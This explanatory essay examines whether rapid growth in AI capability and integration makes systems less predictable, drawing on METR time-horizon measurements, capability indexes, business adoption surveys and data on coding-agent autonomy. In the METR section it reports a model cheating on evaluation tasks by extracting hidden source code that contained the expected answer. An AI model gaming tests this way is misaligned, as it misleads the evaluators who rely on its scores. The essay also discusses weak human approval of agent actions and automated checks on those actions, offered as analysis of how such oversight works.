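# Does rapid growth in AI capability and integration make systems less predictable?

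## The argument and what its terms mean

Within a few years, artificial intelligence (AI) has moved from research laboratories into software development, finance, transport and public services. A common argument holds that this makes the systems people depend on less predictable, because the tools change fast and more work passes through them. On 17 November 2026, after a week of outages at large companies and government agencies, Mark Warner, vice-chairman of the United States Senate's intelligence committee, said that AI "is moving faster than our ability to manage its consequences". The Los Angeles Times quoted his statement in *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*

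The sentence is too loose to test as it stands. Warner spoke of managing consequences, and people can foresee a consequence and still fail to manage it. *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, from the Indian news agency IANS, reports that he suspected AI was finding security flaws faster than organisations could safely install the repairs, an assessment he called preliminary. He did not blame AI systems that had misbehaved. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that a day later two other senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, wrote to the head of the White House's AI task force that the country's defences were "not keeping pace" with AI's power to find and exploit weaknesses in software. All three senators compare two speeds but leave open what follows from the comparison.

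Ravi Venkatesan, a former chairman of Microsoft India, gave a fuller version in an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times. People, he argued, build systems faster than they can understand, run or repair them. Most AI runs on a handful of models and cloud providers. Agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions through software tools, will add decisions that few people can trace, while the engineers who understood the older systems move on. (He leans on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that tightly linked, complicated systems have serious accidents sooner or later.) Set out in steps, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

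1. The capability of AI grows exponentially.
2. Organisations build AI into more systems, and into more critical ones, and give it more authority to act.
3. People's ability to foresee what AI will do does not keep pace.
4. Connections between systems, and the components that systems share, make failures spread.

So the systems that depend on AI become more prone to consequences that nobody foresaw.

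These are the capability, integration, foresight and connection premises. They do not quite establish the conclusion, because the argument also assumes that nothing offsets the new faults. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, grants that AI can improve electricity, transport, finance and health care, partly by helping them to detect problems and respond to disruption. If the same tools catch more faults than they introduce, the conclusion can be false even when all four premises are true.

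### Capability and integration

Capability is what an AI system can do at all, and researchers measure it by success on tasks of stated difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, adds that a capability holds "in specific conditions". For example, a model that solves a clearly stated programming problem may fail when a customer describes the same problem badly.

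A quantity grows exponentially if the time it takes to double stays constant. Its value after time t is C₀ × 2^(t/d), where C₀ is its starting value and d is the doubling time. With a doubling time of six months, it grows fourfold in one year and sixteenfold in two. A test score can't keep doubling because it cannot pass 100%, so a score that flattens near the top may mean only that the test has too few hard questions to measure further improvement.

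Integration is how far other systems and decisions depend on AI. It has three components, which can vary separately. Breadth is the number of people and organisations that use the AI, authority is what it may do without asking anyone, and criticality is how much harm follows if the task goes wrong. A writing assistant on every desk in a ministry has great breadth and almost no authority. A failure would do far more harm in a program that switches circuits on a power grid, even though very few people use it.

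People easily mistake capability for integration, as the European Union's AI Act shows. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects that such a threshold may miss a small model deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a huge one on which little depends. This objection matters to the whole argument because capability and integration can grow separately. A new model that sets a record on a mathematics test raises capability without changing integration, while a hospital that adopts a ten-year-old classifier increases integration without any advance in capability.

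### Reliability and predictability

Accuracy is the average share of tasks that an agent completes correctly. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably it behaves. Suppose two agents each complete half of their tasks. The first always succeeds at invoices and always fails at contracts, while the second has an even chance of succeeding at either. They are equally accurate, but an employer can plan around only the first. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw this approach from aviation and nuclear engineering, and they stress that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its range. A pocket calculator, for example, can do very little but does it consistently.

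Bengio and colleagues use "reliability" differently. They define it as consistently performing the intended function under the conditions for which a system was designed, so success is part of the definition. This is closer to ordinary speech, but it is poorly suited to asking whether reliability improves as accuracy does, since anything that raises the success rate will tend to raise reliability by definition.

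Predictability is how well someone can say in advance what a system will be able to do, or when it will fail. An investor or a regulator wants to know what next year's models will be able to do, while a doctor wants to know whether today's model will misread a particular scan. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers both questions, from a single query to the direction of the whole field, and illustrates the narrower one with six imaginary self-driving systems. All six have the same average performance, 62.5%, over roads that vary in how winding and how foggy they are. One system's failures depend almost entirely on bends, so a passenger can check the map and decide whether to take the train instead. Another's depend on fog. For two of the six, no simple rule about bends and fog identifies the bad journeys. The average doesn't distinguish these systems, although most passengers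 would care a great deal which one they were in.

A system can fail predictably, so *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) keeps predictability separate from reliability. Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one part of reliability and ask whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For example, an agent should complete 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. The choice of terms matters little as long as any claim about predictability makes clear who is predicting and what they are predicting.

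Predictability also does not require anyone to foresee the exact output. Nearly everyone can guess who will win a game against a strong chess program, even though few can guess the program's next move. Users of AI that writes or designs often want something they could not have produced themselves, and they need to know beforehand whether it will be good.

### Systemic fragility

Systemic fragility is the tendency of a whole system to suffer losses out of proportion to the fault that began them. It is different from having unreliable parts. An office with ten unreliable printers can still get its printing done if any printer can do any job. A system can also be fragile when all its parts work. Suppose a hundred shops use purchasing programs that stock up when a supplier's price drops. When the price drops, a hundred large orders arrive at once and the supplier cannot fill them, even though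 no program has malfunctioned. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes systemic risk from AI by its source, which is the way systems interact with one another and with markets or institutions, even when each works exactly as its designers intended.

The connection premise conflates two ways that failures become widespread. Several services may share a weakness and fail under the same conditions, or a failure in one service may cause the next to fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the first common-mode failure and the second propagation through dependencies, and warns that correlation alone does not demonstrate a cascade. An operator can address shared weaknesses by using more varied systems, and propagation by keeping one service's failure from reaching the next. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artficial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment for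 the German Informatics Society, extends the idea to environmental harms that arise from AI's place in economic and physical infrastructure and spread through feedback. These are separate from the effects of the electricity and water that AI uses directly.

### Three readings of the conclusion

"More prone to unforeseen consequences" can mean that failures become more frequent, larger, or harder to foresee. These meanings correspond to parts of an old analysis of risk by Kaplan and Garrick, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI. Kaplan and Garrick divide risk into scenarios, their likelihoods, and their consequences. More frequent failures mean higher likelihoods, and larger failures mean worse consequences. If failures are harder to foresee, either some scenarios are missing from the list or nobody can soundly estimate the likelihood of those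 on it.

Evidence for one reading is not evidence for the others. Warner told WTVR in *Warner on recent tech outages* that he expects a period of outages as companies hurry to repair their software, and then systems that are safer than before. Both can be true because they concern different periods, just as replacing a city's water mains causes more interruptions this year but fewer burst pipes over the next ten.

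The size of losses needs separate treatment because averages hide it. Suppose one payment system loses €100 on one task in a hundred, and another loses €1 million on one task in a million. Both have an expected loss (probability multiplied by severity) of €1 per task. The first system's owner sees losses daily and can budget for them. The second system has a 37% chance of completing a million tasks without any loss, and its owner may then conclude that it is perfectly safe. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that expected risk can rate an extreme but very improbable harm as minimal. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for the same reason, since an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would otherwise get a respectable average.

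Judging whether a failure was foreseeable requires a record of what people expected beforehand, not just a count of failures or the size of the worst one. If an operator's risk register already listed the failure, with a fair estimate of its likelihood, the failure was foreseeable however severe it was. This evidence is harder to get than a count of failures, because organisations publish their risk registers far less readily than their outages.

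### Rates and totals

Even the simplest reading, more failures, could mean a higher failure rate or a higher total. One million tasks at a failure rate of 1% produce 10,000 failures. If developers halve the rate to 0.5% and users respond by handing over ten million tasks, the total rises to 50,000. The total falls only if the rate falls by a larger factor than the number of tasks grows. With ten times as many tasks, the rate would have to drop below 0.1%.

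Gasiola and colleagues describe the same problem in the law. The AI Act defines risk through the probability of harm, which could mean the probability for one interaction with an AI system or for all interactions in a year. The chance that a single interaction causes harm is usually low, but the chance that at least one does so during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and over time. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 63% over a million tasks and more than 99.99% over ten million. Both figures are correct, so a provider that wants to look safe can quote the one for a single interaction while its critics quote the one for the year.

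Whether the larger total is a loss depends on who, if anyone, did the nine million extra tasks before, so a count of AI failures without that baseline is little help to either side of the argument. If people did those tasks and also failed 1% of the time, total failures fell from 100,000 (90,000 by people and 10,000 by the tool) to 50,000, even though AI's failures rose fivefold. If nobody did them, the extra 40,000 failures are a real addition, and we must weigh them against the value of the new work.

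### What would refute each premise

The capability premise would be false if the doubling time lengthened steadily from one generation of models to the next, as measured on tests that still had hard questions left. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically, so the trend the premise describes may end. The argument could work without the word "exponentially", since linear growth would also outpace foresight that doesn't improve. A doubling time that held steady for years would somewhat weaken the foresight premise, because forecasters can extend a steady curve.

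Strong evidence against the integration premise would be that AI use had levelled off, or that it was spreading only through work in which mistakes do little harm and a person approves every result. A survey that finds more companies using AI shows that use is wider, but not that anyone has given the software more authority or a more critical task.

Refuting the foresight premise requires forecasts that people wrote down in advance. The premise would be false if predictions of what new models could do, and of which tasks they would fail, stayed as accurate or improved while capability rose. It could also be partly false, if forecasters got better at anticipating the next model's abilities while users got no better at predicting its next mistake. Stories of surprise are weak evidence either way, because with so many people watching so many systems, someone is always surprised.

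The connection premise would be false if services that share a model failed together no more often than services that don't, and if losses stayed close to the fault that caused them. To establish a cascade, those who defend the premise have to trace the fault from one system to the next, because five outages in a week may have five separate causes.

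## How fast AI capability has grown

The best-known evidence that AI capability has grown rapidly is a chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. The chart plots each model's time horizon against its release date. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It measures task difficulty, not how long the software can run unsupervised. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

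### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours.) The professionals have about five years' relevant experience on average but are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an estimate.

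The model then attempts every task several times in separate runs. METR makes six per task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a description by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives about eight. Reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated and correct the scores. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and gives a probability of success for a task of any length:

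p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two is as large a step as going from ten to twenty. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The probability is 80% when (t/h)^k equals 1/4. If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

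Task length only partly determines whether a model succeeds, so its chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

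### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

Few people would hand important work to a tool that fails half the time, so they may want to use the same curve to find tasks at which a model almost never fails. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, the estimated task length drops sharply even at 80% success. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's figures at the time as 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

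The ratio of those two numbers determines the slope. Since 4^(1/k) = 289/27, or about 10.7, k is about 0.58. Success reaches 99% where (t/h)^k equals 1/99, which gives a t of 0.11 minutes. By this calculation, a model with a horizon of almost five hours reached 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds or less.

The seven-second estimate is too uncertain to plan around. If the 80% horizon had been 40 minutes instead of 27, the same arithmetic would have given 25 seconds, and the real uncertainty was much larger than that. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon alone ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate falls smoothly toward zero as tasks get shorter. A model that fails one task in fifty by misreading the instructions, however short the task, has no 99% horizon. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would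 require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

METR expects the true 99% horizon to show a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about growth across many models, but it can be wrong for a single model. Opus 4.5, for example, set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models.

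### How quickly the horizon doubles

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. An exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and also better than a hyperbola, in which the doubling time would keep shrinking.

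The estimated doubling time depends on which years and tasks are included. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228, increased the number that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and remeasured some of the same models. Although the models hadn't changed, the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. The table shows the effect, with the figure from METR's November update in the last row.

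| Period and tasks | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, original tasks | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Even the larger collection soon became too easy. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

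Cheating also made capability harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR found that the time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may underrate a model that could also have solved the task honestly.

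METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new collection includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from the technology news site The Information: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year.

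That rate is faster than the original paper's seven months and slower than January's 89 days. Because the tasks have changed, these differences don't show whether growth sped up or slowed down. The update shows that rapid exponential growth continued on tasks hard enough to measure the newest models.

An outside check supports the growth rate more than it supports the horizons. METR treats its figure for how long each task takes a person as exact, although the figure may come from a few people or from an estimate (METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in January's collection). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised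 them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor too, and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, they would have finished sooner than an average professional, so the recorded times for long tasks would be too short and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

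### Tasks that a program cannot check

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer quickly. It is much harder to apply to choices such as which research question to pursue, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good.

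METR's November update included tasks of that sort. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the researchers considered none of them useful. METR nevertheless rated the designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" it for models of a year earlier. These ratings are not numerical, so they cannot be used to calculate a doubling time. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

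Earlier in the year, METR tried measuring AI capability in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. People in the contest needed about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no real gain, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 managed about 1% and 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon was $3,300. Newer models did better here too, but two successful models are too few to show whether the growth is exponential.

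Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of office workers. It stresses differences that METR itself lists between its tasks and real ones. Mistakes in METR's tasks are rarely penalised, and the tasks seldom require using a scarce resource sparingly and never involve dealing with other agents. METR agrees that the agents it tests do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic test. This limits what the chart can show about employment, but the measured growth is still real, since software that passes increasingly hard automatic tests can do something it could not do before.

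### Exponential in which unit?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines models' results on many tests into one score. The best score has risen in a nearly straight line over the same period. Epoch estimates the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

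A straight line and an exponential curve can describe the same progress. In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has measured, a gain of about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. OpenAI's 16.4 points would mean one every 3.7 months, very close to the figure in METR's update. Similarly, every ten-decibel increase multiplies a sound's power by ten, so power grows exponentially when decibels rise steadily.

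Whether capability growth is exponential therefore depends on the unit used to measure it. An argument based only on growth being exponential proves little, because the growth may not be exponential on another scale. The argument needs a unit that matters to the people who depend on the system. Hours of human work are a good candidate, since they are relevant to how much a person has to check when an agent finishes a job.

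On a steady trend, the index gains the same number of points every year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times (quoted in the newsletter thezvi). If the rule of thumb holds, gaining points twice as fast halves the doubling time, so growth would be faster than a steady exponential.

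The Argentine news site Infobae reports that METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's firmest estimate is that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An earlier Anthropic document put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's estimate is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models.

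METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, again with great uncertainty. On the simplest reading, without that help the company would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old rate instead of twice the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute (the processing power used for training) was not the cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR gave these polls little weight because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's speed is not the same as the company's.

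Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, notes that the redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80%. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and he cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster. The acceleration in test scores has reasonable support,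 but the explanation for it rests, for now, on the judgement of METR, a careful organisation that has seen data other people have not.

### Real work inside AI companies

Naam's main objection is that work inside AI companies is far messier than the tasks in METR's tests, and that agents are much worse at it. He accepts that METR's chart may be right about the tasks it contains.

His best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates how often coding agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. In October, agents still failed on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, although METR estimated from its own tests that autumn that the best models could do a week's work.

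Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. For Google, which has published similar data for a single period, his estimate is about nine minutes. His OpenAI number is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. He then used the rule of thumb to predict task lengths for the same models from METR's tests. The predictions were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google.

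METR had already explained part of this gap. It warns that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, and Naam acknowledges that earlier estimates put the difference between an outsider and an expert as high as tenfold. A constant gap would not matter for long, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 3.6 months each, ability at real work would reach the current test level in a year and a half. This assumes that ability at real work doubles as fast as ability on tests. Naam says it doesn't, because he finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

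OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middles of the two ranges, a curve of METR's form drawn through the rates crosses 50% at about 51 minutes for March and about two hours and 13 minutes for October. The 50% horizon therefore doubled roughly every five months, a little slower than in METR's tests. The 80% horizon rose only slightly, from about 13 minutes to about 16.

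The 80% figures are as suspect as the seven seconds for Opus 4.5, because they extrapolate a curve well beyond the success rates used to fit it. But if they are even roughly right, Naam and his opponents disagree partly because they are looking at different success rates. OpenAI's agents would have become much better at tasks they used to fail, but only slightly better at finishing short tasks reliably, which matters more to someone who has to depend on them.

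The mix of tasks complicates any such comparison. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An agent whose rates stayed the same would average 52% on an even mix of these jobs, but about 39% if the coding jobs rose to three-quarters of the total. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed what they hand over as the models improved. If they now hand over harder work, the company's figures understate progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct, which could instead make the agents seem more capable than they are.

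Epoch AI, which maintains the ECI, found a similar gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks that Epoch's employees do. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This is evidence about how capable the models are, not how fast they have improved, so it supports only half of Naam's case.

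The claim that AI capability has grown rapidly is well supported for work that a program can check. For work inside companies, OpenAI's data show rapid improvement from a much lower starting point, but they cover only seven months, which is too short to establish an exponential trend.

### What flattening would look like

METR has so far seen no evidence that growth in the time horizon is slowing. That doesn't rule out a ceiling, because growth towards a ceiling looks almost exactly exponential in its early stages. METR warns that small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of where the ceiling is.

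A slowdown could come with little warning. In the standard model of growth toward a ceiling, the growth rate falls by the fraction of the ceiling already reached. If the doubling time started at 3.6 months, a horizon at 10% of its ceiling would still be doubling every four months, a change hardly anyone would notice. About 11 months later, the horizon would be at half its ceiling and the doubling time would be 7.2 months.

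One disappointing model would not show that growth had slowed, because METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covered a thirteenfold range, which is more than a year's growth at the current rate. Refuting the premise of rapid growth would require the doubling time to lengthen steadily across leading models from several companies, on long tasks for which METR had timed people instead of estimating how long they would take. The ECI's growth should slow at the same time. By Naam's rule of thumb, if the doubling time lengthened from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the index would gain about eight points a year instead of about 17.

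The public chart could also flatten while capability kept growing, because companies do not release everything they build. Anthropic's results for METR included three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. If safety concerns or cost led companies to hold back more of their best systems, released models would fall further behind internal ones. Internal records like OpenAI's would help show whether capability was still growing, if the company tested each new model on the same set of real tasks and published results at the 80% success rate as well as the 50% rate.

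## How far AI has been built into work and critical services

Even a model that can do a week's work has no effect on a hospital that doesn't use it. The evidence on how much organisations depend on AI is uneven. Statistics offices, banks and AI companies publish a great deal about how widely AI is used. There is less evidence about how much authority AI systems are given, and most of it concerns coding agents. There is very little about how critical the tasks that depend on AI are.

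### Breadth

For its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks roughly 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the survey covering the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% said yes, up from 17.3% a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultant Kent Applied tracks the results.

The U.S. Census Bureau has changed its question about businesses' AI use twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) sets out the wording. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", which also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails. Among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026. A chart that joins the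 two series would show AI use more than doubling in five months, but the later figure covers a wider range of uses.

The second change came in October 2026, after a presidential order renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in federal documents. The share of firms that did not know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9% between one survey and the next, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, but the possibility is a good reason to judge the trend from the 24 surveys between the two changes. Each business answers once every twelve weeks, so a twelve-week average covers the whole sample once.

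| Twelve weeks to | Average share of firms using AI | Growth on the previous twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 6% |
| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 10% |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 12% |

The growth rate rose each time, so the series is not exponential, though four averages are too few to tell whether the rate will keep rising. Adoption is also growing more slowly than AI capability. At 12% every twelve weeks, the share of firms would double in about 17 months, while METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the time horizon is 3.6 months. The share is also already at 25%, so it can double only twice before it reaches 100%.

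Firms have predicted this spread rather well. At the start of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) notes that adoption at the end of June was in line with those plans. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that firms' answers in the winter of 2025–26 implied that 22% would be using AI within six months. The surveys from mid-May to late July found that between 20.6% and 21.8% were using it.

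*OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists OpenAI's own counts of weekly users for ChatGPT, the largest chatbot. The number grew roughly exponentially, doubling from 100 million to 200 million in nine months, to 400 million in another six, and to 800 million by October 2025, eight months later. Had it kept doubling every eight months, ChatGPT would have had about 2.1 billion weekly users by late September 2026, but it had 1.2 billion. OpenAI claims to have gained 200 million of those users in only two months, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, so growth has not simply slowed.

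Other surveys of firms give far higher figures than the Census Bureau's. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI. Goldman Sachs put the share at 86% among small businesses that had been through its training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. Large firms use AI more, so the Census Bureau's figure for the winter of 2025–26 rises from 18% of firms to 32% when weighted by employment. Owners who sign up for a bank's training programme are also unlikely to be typical.

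These percentages don't show how much a firm depends on AI, since a firm that uses it to write advertisements could keep operating for a week without it. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firm over three years. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. In the Census Bureau's data, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

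### Authority

The fullest public data on what agents do without supervision comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long each of the agent's turns lasts, from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median is about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

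That near-doubling in three months reflects the most ambitious use by a few people, since nearly every percentile below the 99th barely moved. It also isn't comparable with METR's trend, because time horizons don't measure running time. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) gave similar figures. They considered a run of 15 to 25 minutes long, and such runs came up mainly with prototypes and very experienced users.

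People loosen their control over an agent as they get used to it. New users of Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from checking each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as supplying missing context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or doing too much.

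Academic data on real coding sessions suggests that people object to an agent's work much more often than they stop it. In *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted at most about 5% of the time but pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Objecting afterwards is usually enough with code, because a developer can discard the result, but it would not help if an agent had already sent a payment.

Human approval may also provide less oversight than it appears to. Users accept 97% of Claude Code's requests to take a single action but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many people approve requests without reading them, though the 97% rate alone could also mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. A quarter of interactive sessions now start in a mode that skips these requests.

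In February 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action an agent took. From 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks the ones it judges risky. Anthropic then announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. A company with a stable number of users can therefore give an agent much more authority in a single software update, and an adoption survey would not detect the change.

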